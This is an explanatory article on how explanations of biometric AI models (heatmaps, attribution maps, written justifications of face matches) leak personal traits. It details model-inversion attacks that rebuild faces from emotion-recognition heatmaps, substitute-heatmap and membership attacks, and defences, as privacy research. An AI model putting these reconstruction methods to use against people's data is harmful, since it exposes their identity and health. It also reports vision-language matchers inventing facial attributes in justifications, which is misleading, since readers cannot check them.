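# How explanations of biometric AI can reveal personal traits

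## What an explanation of a biometric decision contains

A biometric system recognises or classifies people from measurements of their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, a fingerprint, a voice, or a way of walking or typing. Many such systems now use neural networks, which use millions of learned numbers to turn a measurement into a score, without an explanation of the result. Explainable AI is a family of methods for explaining such scores afterwards, for instance with a heatmap that marks the regions of a photograph on which the score depended. Regulators, doctors and the people being judged all have reasons to want these explanations. But an explanation is also data about the person, computed from their face, scan or walk, and it can reveal things that the decision alone does not, such as the person's name, an illness, or somebody else's medical record.

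The EU's AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). Such data can be used to authenticate people, identify them, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions, according to the European Commission's *Recital 14*. Face recognition is the most familiar case. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) lists border management, law enforcement, financial services and access control among the fields that use biometric recognition, and notes that a camera can recognise a face at a distance without any action by the person. The same paper describes explanations as a support for human oversight. An officer who has to confirm or reject a match needs more information than a number.

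Medical models look for disease in an X-ray, a retinal photograph or another clinical recording, and they come with the same kinds of heatmap. *Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on Visual Explanation in Digestive Endoscopy* reviews these heatmaps for images taken inside the gut. Behavioural models draw conclusions from what people do, such as how they move their eyes, type or use a phone. Biometric, medical and behavioural models overlap, because a single recording of someone walking can identify them, show how they behave and possibly reveal a disease. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell 57 healthy people apart by their walk. Their aim was clinical, and they note that gait can predict diabetes, dementia or Parkinson's disease years before a doctor diagnoses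 it.

Identity is who a person is, while a soft biometric is a trait that describes someone without singling them out. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) gives gender, ethnicity, stride length, eye colour and clothing as examples, and notes that recognition systems use them to narrow a search. *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* (2019) adds that anyone can deduce such traits from the data that a system collects for recognition. A sensitive trait is one whose disclosure can harm the person, such as health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Many traits are both soft and sensitive. *From Noise to Feature* (2021) summarises a taxonomy of soft biometrics that lists ethnicity and race under demographics, body mass index and skin quality in a medical group, and hats and scarves together with facial expressions. A headscarf may reveal more than a hat because it can indicate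 the wearer's religion.

A model can encode such traits without being trained to do so. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 authentication models on 9 data sets of gaze, voice, typing and gait. Each model turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for every recording of the same person. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to guess gender from the embedding alone. The best guesses were right 94.8% of the time for voice, 77.8% for gaze, 70.4% for gait and 69.1% for typing. The paper compares these results with a chance level of 50%, which makes the weaker ones look better than they are. The typing data behind the 69.1% come from 60 men and 39 women, so always answering "man" might score about 61%. Results also depended on the model's design. On recordings of the same 53 walkers, gender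 guesses were right in 70.4% of cases with one gait network and 50.2% with another, which is no better than chance. Khan and colleagues did not test explanations, but a heatmap computed inside such a network draws on information that already includes the trait.

### How attribution maps work

An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, a moment in a stride or an entry in a health record, by its contribution to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a single number, such as the score for "this is passenger 41", and the map as a list of $d$ scores, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$. Attribution methods differ in how they calculate these scores.

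The cheapest is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures how fast the score would move if pixel $i$ changed a little. A pixel can matter a great deal and still get a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off and small changes no longer move it. Multiplying by the pixel's own value gives gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

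For a linear model without a constant term these products add up to the score. For most other models they do not.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. An image network of the usual convolutional type passes a picture through layers of filters, and each filter produces an activation map, a small grid that records where in the picture the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the activation maps $A^k$ of the last such layer and form a weighted sum:

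$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of map $k$. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, leaving only evidence in favour of the decision. The result is a coarse grid, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then stretches it to the size of the photograph.

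Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a stock of relevance and pass it back one layer at a time. Typically each unit divides its share among the units below it in proportion to what they had fed into it. The governing rule is that the total stays the same from layer $l+1$ to layer $l$, all the way down to the pixels:

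$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Bach and colleagues are careful to say that this rule alone guarantees neither a unique map nor a meaningful one.

These are different calculations, and they give different answers. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Two hospitals that run the same model with different explanation software could therefore give out quite different information about the same patient.

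An explanation can also be a Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added to the calculation. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed input that would have received a different decision. For face recognition, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) phrases this as the question "How would this face need to change to no longer match?" A case-based explanation justifies a decision by showing a similar earlier case, which in medicine is an earlier patient.

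### A model with three inputs

A linear model with weights (2, −1, 0) multiplies three measurements of a person by those weights and adds the results. For someone whose measurements are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.6.

The gradient map is (2, −1, 0). These are the model's weights, which are the same for everyone, so the map reveals nothing about this person. Gradient times input is (1.8, −0.2, 0). Anyone who knows the weights can recover the first two measurements exactly by dividing 1.8 by 2 and −0.2 by −1. The third measurement stays hidden because its weight is 0.

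A reader could get the weights from a gradient map, for example. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies that use explanations to attack privacy or secrecy, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out that one gradient query is enough to identify all the weights of a linear model. This also helps anyone who wants to copy the model, which harms its owner more than the person whose decision is explained. A gradient map that is harmless on its own therefore supplies the weights needed to read the other map.

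Changing the method does not necessarily help. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a common variant of LRP also gives weight times input on a linear model. Occlusion, which blanks out one input at a time and records the drop in the score, gives the same result.

A misleading explanation can leak just as much as an accurate one. To illustrate their warning, Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the total. On the example, it yields (1.44, 0.16, 0). These numbers still add up to 1.6, but the second measurement, which lowered the score, now appears to have raised it. A reader who knows the weights and the rule, and knows that the measurements cannot be negative, can still solve for 0.9 and 0.2.

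Real networks are not linear. Their gradients change with the input, so even a plain gradient map carries some trace of the person, but an attacker can't recover a face by simple division and has to train a second network to do it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained such a network in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* and found that gradient times input helped the reconstruction most, followed by Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and LRP. Gradient times input ranks first, as the small example would suggest, but LRP's last place is odd. Zhao and colleagues reason that the gradient and LRP convey only sensitivity and hold no direct information about the image. However, LRP's basic rule uses the value of each input to divide up the relevance, and on a linear model LRP can give the same map as gradient times input. LRP's low ranking may be specific to one network and one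 variant of the method, so it is weak evidence that LRP is the safe choice.

### Four kinds of disclosure

The three-input model reveals a trace of its input. This does little harm when the input is three unlabelled measurements, but a lot when it is a face. Developers also often lay the heatmap over the photograph, so the explanation contains the input itself.

An explanation can also show a revealing cue directly, as when a face-matching system marks a beard, a scar or a headscarf as decisive. The reader can see the cue in the map or caption without inverting anything. Deleting a sensitive trait from the model's inputs does not reliably keep explanations from revealing it. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Duddu and Boutet on four data sets and four model families. In these experiments, a classifier inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received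 those attributes, because other features acted as proxies for them.

Explanations sometimes show another person's data. Case-based explanations do so by design, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, warns that explanations by example can breach privacy when they reveal actual data points. Explanations of face recognition can also show another person's data unintentionally. A similarity score belongs to a pair of images, so an explanation of the score has to deal with both (*From Measurement to Mitigation*, 2026). If the match is false, the second image shows someone else.

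The explanation may also reveal who was in the training data. A model often behaves a little differently on records from its training set, and this difference can show up in simple statistics of the map, such as how much its values vary. This matters little when the training data is a large collection of celebrity photographs, but if a model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, knowing that someone was in the data strongly suggests that they have HIV. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system releases, can protect these people when developers apply it in training, but that protection does not extend to a new person whose scan the finished model explains.

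Allana and colleagues distinguish intentional attacks from unintentional exposure, and these four include both. Recovering an input or testing for membership generally takes an attacker with some skill and a fair amount of auxiliary data. Any reader can see a visible cue or another patient's image, and that reader may mean no harm. Research has concentrated on attacks, especially those that least affect the person whose decision is being explained. Of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, 13 concern copying a model, nine concern training membership, and only four try to recover a person's data or a hidden attribute (one study counts twice). Most used images or tables. Audio and sequential data, which would include voice and gait, have received little attention.

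### Marginal leakage

A decision leaks something by itself. A refusal at an automatic passport gate already shows that the system found no good match. To judge the explanation fairly, one has to subtract what an observer could have learned without it. Oksuz and colleagues define this marginal leakage as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

Here $M$ is any measure of how well an attacker $A$ succeeds, $o$ is the model's output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries the attacker may make. Everything except $e$ must stay fixed.

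In the three-input example, let $M$ be the number of measurements that an outsider who knows the weights can determine for certain. From the score of 1.6 alone the answer is none. A person with measurements (0.8, 0, 0.5) would get the same score. With gradient times input the answer is two, so the marginal leakage is two. With the plain gradient map it is zero. The baseline is not complete ignorance, though. If all measurements lie between 0 and 1, a score of 1.6 already confines the first to between 0.8 and 1 and the second to between 0 and 0.4. (The midpoints of those ranges happen to be the true values, but the outsider has no way of knowing that.)

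Few experiments cleanly isolate how much explanations add to an attack. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership attack by Liu and colleagues that used explanations and did far better than older attacks. But the attack also used a new procedure with many queries per record. When Liu and colleagues ran a version without explanations, it still beat the older attacks by a wide margin, so the explanations don't account for the whole gain.

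Because of the term $K$, marginal leakage depends on the reader as much as on the map. A border officer who can see the traveller learns nothing about the traveller's beard from a heatmap centred on it. Someone who finds the same report in a stolen file, without the photograph, may learn that the traveller has a beard. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to identify three parties, who may be the same person or different people: the caller who requests the explanation, the person whose data it concerns, and the adversary.

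### Five routes to an outsider

Oksuz and colleagues sort attacks into five routes by which an explanation can reach the adversary. The biometric examples in the table are illustrations, and several are adapted from situations that Zhao and colleagues describe.

| Route | How the outsider gets the explanation | Biometric example |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The system returns it in answer to the outsider's own query | A passport-control service answers any submitted photograph with a match and a heatmap |
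| Attacker-derived | The outsider works it out from the system's predictions | An emotion-recognition service returns only scores, and the outsider trains a similar model that supplies the missing heatmap |
| Secondary disclosure | An explanation made for someone else leaks, or its owner shares it | A driver posts a heatmap online to dispute a drowsiness alert |
| Privileged access | The outsider gets hold of material meant for developers or auditors | A contractor opens the debugging maps of a face model |
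| Released global artefact | The owner publishes a simplified stand-in for the whole model | A vendor publishes a decision tree that imitates its typing-recognition model |

Withholding explanations, or limiting how many queries each user can make, protects mainly against attacks that use explanations released by the target service. An attacker can instead derive a heatmap without the service providing one, and in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, these derived heatmaps were nearly as useful for reconstruction as the real ones.

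Query limits also don't help once a report has left the system. Zhao and colleagues consider reports exposed through breached storage, interception in transit and sharing on social media. The person a report describes may well share it themselves, since a major purpose of explanations is to help people contest decisions. An attacker can practise on explanations of their own data, where they know the right answer, then apply what they learned to a stranger's report. The appropriate safeguards are the usual ones for confidential records, such as encryption, access rights and early deletion.

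People with privileged access tend to see more detailed explanations. Grad-CAM combines many activation maps into one, but a developer may want to inspect them separately. Zhao and colleagues found that the separate maps gave an attacker more information than the combined map. They doubt that anyone would show the separate maps to ordinary users, but note that an attacker could find them if the interface does not restrict access.

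Naretto and colleagues, whose study the review includes, found that a published stand-in for a whole model can reveal more about whose data was used in training than the original model does. This is possible even though the stand-in contains no report on any particular person, which makes it look like the safest of the five. Its owner also cannot take it back once people have downloaded it.

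## Faces reconstructed from emotion-recognition heatmaps

An emotion-recognition model returns a short list of scores, such as 98% happy and 1% surprised. Many faces could produce the same scores, so the scores alone don't identify anyone. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues tested whether the accompanying heatmap lets an outsider recognise the person by rebuilding the photograph. Rebuilding an input from a model's output is called model inversion. Their examples are systems that judge whether a driver is drowsy or a class is paying attention. People whose job or grade depends on such a judgement need an explanation to dispute it, but they may also have good reason to keep the picture private.

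### Inversion before heatmaps

The first model inversion attacks did not use explanations. *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces model inversion to a 2014 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues, which recovered patients' genetic markers from the medicine doses that a simple linear model recommended. A year later, Fredrikson and two co-authors attacked face recognition by searching for the picture that best fitted a given person's name. The pictures were blurry, and the method gave only one per person because it worked from the name rather than from a particular photograph.

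In 2019 Yang and colleagues replaced the search with a second neural network that learns to turn outputs back into inputs. Others added image generators that had learned the general look of faces from public photographs. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reported that its generator-based attack identified people about 75% better than existing work. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) reports that 45% of faces could be identified after the best earlier attack on a strong recognition model.

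That 45% can't be compared with the heatmap attack's results because the attacks have different aims. The generator-based attacks produce a typical face of someone in the training data, and the one by Zhang and colleagues needs access to the model's inner workings. Zhao and colleagues try to rebuild the specific photograph that somebody submitted to a trained model, and that person need not appear in the training data. The different aims also explain why the two papers seem to disagree about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that highly predictive models are more vulnerable to inversion, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the target model's accuracy made no difference to their attack.

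### What the outsider has

The outsider has leaked records, each with a person's scores and heatmap but no photograph. They also have their own collection of face photographs, and they can submit pictures to the model and see its output. They do not know the model's internal numbers, and they have no blurred copy of the missing face, which some earlier attacks required.

By submitting their own photographs, the outsider obtains scores and heatmaps for faces they can see. They use these to train a reconstruction network $A$, which should return the photograph $x$ when it receives the scores $y(x)$ and the heatmap $E(x)$. Training makes the squared pixel differences as small as possible:

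$$L = \sum_x \big(A(y(x), E(x)) - x\big)^2$$

The outsider then feeds in a leaked record and looks at the face that comes out.

The squared error explains why scores alone work so badly. When many different faces fit the same input, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average. Given six emotion scores, often with one close to 1 and the rest close to 0, the network can do little better than draw an average happy or angry face. Zhao and colleagues found that reconstructions from scores alone looked much the same for different people. Heatmaps differ between two happy people, so the network can use them to lower its error by departing from the average.

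### Why spatial layout matters

Each cell of a heatmap corresponds to a place in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues compared several reconstruction networks that differ in how much they use this correspondence.

The simplest design flattens the heatmap by writing its rows one after another as a single long list. This keeps every number, but in a map of 128 × 128 pixels, a pixel and the one directly below it end up 128 places apart, and nothing in the network's structure marks them as neighbours. The network has to learn this from examples, for thousands of pixels. Flattening performed better than using scores alone but worse than the other designs that used a heatmap.

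A better design scans the map with small filters that respond to local patterns, then condenses the result into a short summary. The summary captures useful features but records their positions only indirectly. A U-Net, a type of network with bypass connections, worked better still. The connections carry the filtered map straight to the reconstruction stage with the same grid size, so a pattern in the upper left of the map can directly shape the upper left of the face. The strongest attack combined a U-Net with the flattened list.

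The positions of the coloured blobs in a heatmap depend on where the person's eyes and mouth are, and a network that preserves positions can use them to reconstruct the face. A heatmap may therefore look anonymous to someone judging it by eye and still contain this information.

### How often the rebuilt faces were recognisable

The emotion experiment used iCV-MEFED, a laboratory collection of 24,120 pictures of 115 people showing six emotions. For face recognition, Zhao and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a set of celebrity pictures from the internet. A third experiment used handwritten digits. In each experiment, half the images went to the target model and half to the attacker, who trained on 80% of that half and tested on the rest.

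Two of the measures compare the images directly, one pixel by pixel and the other by structural similarity, which is closer to how people perceive likeness. For the other two, the researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise the people. One measure is how often it identified the right person from a reconstruction, and the other compares its internal representations of the rebuilt and original faces. Recognition is the more telling test because, as the researchers point out, a face with a smudged nose and chin may still be recognisable from the eyes.

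On the emotion model, adding a heatmap raised the recognition rate up to 33-fold over scores alone, and more detailed explanations raised it up to 42-fold. The paper's text gives only multiples, but these set some limits on the actual rates. Assuming that the multiples share a baseline, the rate from scores alone was at most 2.4%, since no rate can exceed 100%, and the rate with a heatmap was at most 79%. Random guessing among 115 people succeeds 0.87% of the time, so if scores alone did no worse than that, the heatmap brought the rate to at least 29%. Even 29% is a serious leak from a heatmap meant to explain an emotion prediction.

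The rise on CelebA, up to 2.4-fold, means something different because the target model there recognises identity. Its output is a list of 1,000 scores, one for each person. If the model is right, the highest score already identifies the person without any need to reconstruct the face. The outsider learns from the reconstruction how the person looked in that particular photograph.

Jeong and colleagues repeated the attack on handwritten digits, where these two kinds of information are easy to separate. Reconstructions from scores alone showed the correct digit 97.5% of the time, and adding an LRP heatmap raised this to only 98.7%. But structural similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.55 to 0.98. The heatmap mainly added information about the person's handwriting, since the scores were already enough to reveal the digit in almost every case.

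### Whether the attack works on strangers

A reconstruction network could also score well without recovering much of the face from the heatmap. If it was trained on many pictures of each of the 115 people, it might use the heatmap only to identify the person, then generate the face from what it learned in training. The heatmap would still leak identity, but only for people whose photographs the attacker already has.

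The design of the 2021 experiment does not rule this out. Zhao and colleagues say they divided the data in half, but not whether they kept all of a person's pictures in the same half. They cannot have done so on the identity tasks, because they tested the target model on the attacker's half, and a model that picks from a fixed list of people can only recognise those it trained on. They could have done so on the emotion task. If they instead divided the pictures at random, the attack network trained on about 84 pictures of each person whose face it later had to reconstruct.

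They tried one attack on the CelebA model with training pictures from FaceScrub, a different set of celebrity photographs. It still beat an attack that used scores alone, but by less than an attack trained on CelebA did. They do not mention removing celebrities who appear in both sets.

Jeong and colleagues did remove them when they reran the attack on 1,000 CelebA identities, with the same kind of small target network, to test a defence that adds noise to heatmaps. The table shows the share of reconstructions made without the defence that a separate classifier assigned to the right person, averaged over five runs. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

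| What the attacker has | Attack network trained on CelebA | Attack network trained on FaceScrub, shared celebrities removed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Scores and gradient map | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Scores and Grad-CAM map | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Scores and LRP map | 21.5% | 20.9% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so what the attack network learns about the relation between heatmaps and faces carries over to people who were not in its training data. This is the best evidence that the reconstruction is genuine. But the absolute rates are modest, and even with the heatmap that leaked the most, the classifier failed to recognise almost four faces in five.

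The table also concerns a model that recognises identity. Neither Jeong and colleagues' attack nor the FaceScrub test in the 2021 paper targeted an emotion model. So the 33-fold figure, which is more alarming because emotion scores alone reveal so little, has not been checked on strangers.

### Who does the recognising

Zhao and colleagues judged reconstructions with a classifier trained on all the original images in the data set, including the photographs the attacker was trying to rebuild. A reconstruction counted as a success if it resembled the person in the original photograph more than anyone else on a list of 115 or 1,000 people. Jeong and colleagues set a harder test by training their classifier only on the target model's half of the data, which included the same people but not the test photographs.

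Both judges choose from a closed list, which is realistic in some cases but not others. Someone who steals drowsiness reports from a haulage company may well have a staff list with photographs, and 115 drivers is a plausible number. But a person who finds a single heatmap online has no such list and would need to search a far larger collection of faces, where false matches are much more likely. A better recogniser might identify more people from the same images, because the first judge had no practice with reconstructions and the second was as small as the network under attack.

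An outsider can also learn from a reconstructed face whether someone is a woman, or covers her head, even if the face is unrecognisable. Jeong and colleagues trained eight further classifiers to detect gender, bangs, black hair, a goatee, lipstick, earrings, a hat and an open mouth in the reconstructions. They evaluated the results with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. The average was 0.77 for reconstructions that used undefended heatmaps. Their noise defence reduced it to 0.30, close to the result for reconstructions that used scores alone. F1 depends on how common each trait is, so the average does not show how reliable any one of these guesses would be.

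### Which heatmaps leak most

The ranking by Zhao and colleagues comes from the emotion data, with gradient times input revealing the most and LRP the least. Most of the ranking makes sense. Gradient times input contains the pixel values themselves. Grad-CAM contains only a filtered form of the photograph and obscures some detail by adding the activation maps together, but it still reveals more than the plain gradient does.

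A larger map does not necessarily leak more. In this experiment, Grad-CAM maps leaked more than gradient maps, despite being much smaller. For a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, the Grad-CAM map contained 256 numbers and the gradient map 16,384.

In the rerun by Jeong and colleagues, LRP had about twice the recognition rate of either of the other two types tested. It also had the highest structural similarity, at 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the gradient and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, adding an LRP map raised structural similarity from 0.17 to 0.89. By these figures, LRP is the most dangerous of the three, although a developer relying on the 2021 ranking would have chosen it as the safest.

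The two studies may have used different variants of LRP, which could explain the reversal. LRP also seems to have been a late addition to the 2021 study, since an earlier version of the paper ranks only the other three types. The order of gradient and Grad-CAM is also uncertain. The difference between their rates, 10.0% and 11.0%, is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger pictures of 100 kinds of object, the gradient's rate was much higher, at 12.4% against 6.2% for Grad-CAM. Jeong and colleagues did not test gradient times input, so the only grounds for ranking it first are the 2021 experiment and the fact that it contains the pixel values.

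Oksuz and colleagues, who reviewed many kinds of attacks, also find no support for a universal ranking of explanation methods by privacy risk. A regulator would therefore find it hard to justify a rule naming approved heatmap types, and would learn more from testing the actual software on the actual model.

Among explanations of the same type, better ones tended to leak more. Zhao and colleagues measured how well each Grad-CAM map overlapped with the face rather than the black area around it, and found that maps with better overlap gave better reconstructions. Maps that were typical of their emotion also helped the attacker, perhaps because the attack network had been trained on many like them. The strongest network could often reconstruct faces from poor maps too, so lower-quality explanations offer little protection.

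### Why several maps leak more than one

Someone disputing a model's decision may want to know why it did not choose another answer. Grad-CAM can produce a separate heatmap for each possible answer, such as "happy", "angry" or "sad". On the emotion model, recognition rose 39-fold when the attacker had the whole set of heatmaps, compared with 33-fold when the attacker had only one. Grad-CAM builds all the heatmaps from the same activation maps but weights them differently for each emotion, so an attacker with several heatmaps can work out more about the activation maps.

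The rise was 42-fold with the individual activation maps. The emotion network's last convolutional layer has 512 of these maps, each with 256 cells. That makes 131,072 numbers in total, eight times the number of pixels in the photograph.

Zhao and colleagues advise developers to limit how many alternative explanations a user can get. That is sensible but would probably achieve little by itself, because most of the rise comes with the first map and the hundreds that follow add comparatively little.

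### Why switching explanations off did not remove the gain

Zhao and colleagues also attacked models that return no heatmap. The attacker first trains a substitute model on their own photographs and produces heatmaps from it. They then train a network to predict such heatmaps from the target model's scores, and use its predictions in place of the missing explanations. This raised recognition to as much as 2.15 times that of the ordinary attack on scores.

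The improvement has to come from training, because at the moment of the attack the outsider knows only the person's scores. The outsider computes the guessed heatmap from them, so it cannot contain any fact about the person that the scores lack. Training on heatmaps helps the network learn which parts of a face go with which scores, so it can use information in the scores that the ordinary attack left unused.

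The leakage that real heatmaps add should be measured against the best attack possible without them, and the substitute method raises that baseline. The 2021 paper does not specify which data set produced the 2.15-fold figure. If it was CelebA, where real heatmaps gave a 2.4-fold gain, the real ones were only about 12% better than the substitutes, and most of the apparent harm from the explanation was already possible with the scores alone.

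The paper's reconstructions from substitute maps come from models that recognise people, digits or objects, not emotions. The face models return 115 or 1,000 scores per picture, which gives an attacker plenty to extract. Six emotion scores contain far less information, and training cannot recover what is missing. Withholding heatmaps may therefore protect people well when the model only classifies emotions, but do little for users of a face-recognition service that returns all its scores. That service would have to restrict the scores too, for instance by returning only the best match. Jeong and colleagues treat the substitute attack as mainly a problem of model copying, and argue that defences should aim to prevent copying.

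### Small networks, cropped faces and the year 2021

These results are from 2021 and 2022 and come from small networks, so their percentages do not describe the face models in use in 2026. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept their target networks small because deep networks shrink an image many times before the last convolutional layer, which leaves Grad-CAM with a very coarse grid. In the emotion experiment, the grid still had 16 × 16 cells for an image 128 pixels wide. A deeper model would probably reveal less through Grad-CAM, but not necessarily through gradients, LRP or gradient times input, which assign a number to every pixel however deep the network is.

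The researchers also cropped every picture tightly around the face. This makes the attack easier because eyes and mouths appear in roughly the same place each time, leaving the network less to learn. Pictures from a dashboard camera would be messier. But cropping also removed clothing and surroundings, which can identify people too, so it did not make the test easier in every respect.

The 2021 attack is the only one in Oksuz and colleagues' review that rebuilds images from explanations, and they checked for studies up to August 2026. Image generators have improved greatly since 2021, so an attacker today could probably turn the same heatmap into a much sharper face. That face might not be more accurate, because a generator fills in plausible features where the heatmap gives no information, and the attacker may recognise the wrong person.

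## Explanations of face models that point to a visible trait

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' paper had to train a network to turn a heatmap into a face, but a reader doesn't need that skill when an explanation directly shows or names a trait. Such explanations arise easily in face matching, where the system decides whether two photographs show the same person and the explanation has to justify that decision.

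### A map over both photographs

A face matcher turns each photograph into a template, the embedding it uses for recognition. Two widely used networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, produce templates of 128 and 512 numbers. If $\varphi_g$ is the template of the photograph on file and $\varphi_p$ that of the new one, the similarity score is

$$s = \frac{\varphi_g \cdot \varphi_p}{\lVert\varphi_g\rVert\,\lVert\varphi_p\rVert}$$

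The system reports a match when the score $s$ passes a fixed threshold. An explanation is usually a heatmap on each photograph, showing which regions raised or lowered the score.

Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, make these maps by trial and error. Their software hides random parts of one photograph, compares what remains with the intact other photograph, and repeats this with 1,000 different masks. If mask $M_i$ gives the score $s_i$, the heatmap is

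$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} s_i M_i$$

Areas that were visible when the score was high appear bright. The software then swaps the photographs to make the second map. It needs only the scores, so anyone who can submit pairs of photographs and read the exact scores can produce the maps, even if the operator offers no explanations. Making the maps takes about 2,000 comparisons per pair, so a query limit would hinder it.

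A related method in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) marks similar regions when the system reports a match and dissimilar regions when it does not. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, produce both kinds of map from the network's gradients. Their software changes only one of the two photographs, in 500 tiny steps that are each chosen to lower the similarity score. The pixels that change most, after some blurring, form the map of similar regions. Steps that raise the score give the map of dissimilar regions. Zhang and Günther doubt that this second map always makes sense, because it is hard to say which parts of two strangers' faces ought to differ most.

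They also found a fault in Grad-CAM, which assumes that each cell of its coarse grid depends on the pixels beneath it. In the deeper face networks they tested, cells at the top of the grid depended on pixels in the middle of the face. A bright patch over a headscarf might therefore be caused by the eyes or nose, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the headscarf determined the match.

### From a region to a named trait

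A bright patch on the chin in a saliency map could be due to a beard, a scar or the shape of the jaw, and the map alone does not show which. An explanation that names a goatee reveals it to any reader, even if the photographs are blacked out.

A named trait reveals more if it is rare. Suppose an outsider knows that a report concerns one of 1,000 employees, of whom 300 wear glasses and four have a scar through an eyebrow. Mentioning glasses narrows the candidates to 300, while mentioning the scar narrows them to four.

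Several recent systems produce explanations that name traits. *Found in Translation* (2025) computes similarity scores for concepts that people understand, then has a language model put them into words. *AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) breaks the similarity of two faces into comparisons of attributes such as lip colour and the distance between the pupils. Most readers would learn little about a person from pupil distance, but lip colour may show that the person wears lipstick.

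*VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) generates whole paragraphs from the two face templates. One of its training texts, for a pair that does not match, gives each person's skin tone, eye colour and hair, and mentions that one has dreadlocks, a moustache and a goatee. A traveller who received such a text after a failed passport check would learn little about themselves, but if the photograph on file showed someone else, the text would describe that person to them.

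These descriptions may not give the actual reasons for the decision. A language model wrote the training texts using descriptions of the two faces and the correct answer. For one matching pair, the text attributed differences in hair texture and eye colour to lighting or grooming. For another, it described both pictures as showing a woman, then listed facial hair as the minor difference. A model trained on such texts learns to write plausible justifications, which may reveal real traits and still be wrong about what the matcher used.

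*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* uses vision-language models, which take both images and text, for the whole comparison. Four of these models each received 200,000 pairs of photographs and had to return a score and a written justification. The instructions recommended features such as eyebrows, nose and jawline, and told the models to ignore clothing and background. The justifications may therefore omit headscarves, but they could still mention beards or skin tone. The paper also cites a study in which such models matched faces better when they received a recogniser's score and decision, but referred to facial attributes that were invented or impossible to verify. An invented beard reveals nothing true about the person, but a reader without the photograph cannot tell that it is invented.

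### What a face template holds besides identity

An explanation can only reveal a trait truthfully if the data behind it contains information about that trait. Khan and colleagues could guess gender from embeddings of voice and gait. In *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 81 papers, Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) say that biometric data can also encode age, ethnicity and health, and that this information is hard to remove.

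In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from face templates alone. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for people with and without a trait, so that guessing scores 50%. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all photographs, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half of the predictions in which the classifier was most confident. They found 39 attributes easily predictable and another 35 predictable.

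| Attribute | Photo collection | From FaceNet templates | From ArcFace templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | CelebA | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | CelebA | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Hat | CelebA | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Lipstick | CelebA | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| No beard | CelebA | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Pointy nose | CelebA | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Asian | LFW | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | LFW | 95.3% | 63.2% |

Details such as beards, hats and glasses were among the easiest to predict from the templates, and most were easier to predict than the shape of the nose. This is surprising because developers train these networks to recognise a person with or without such details, which should lead the templates to drop them.

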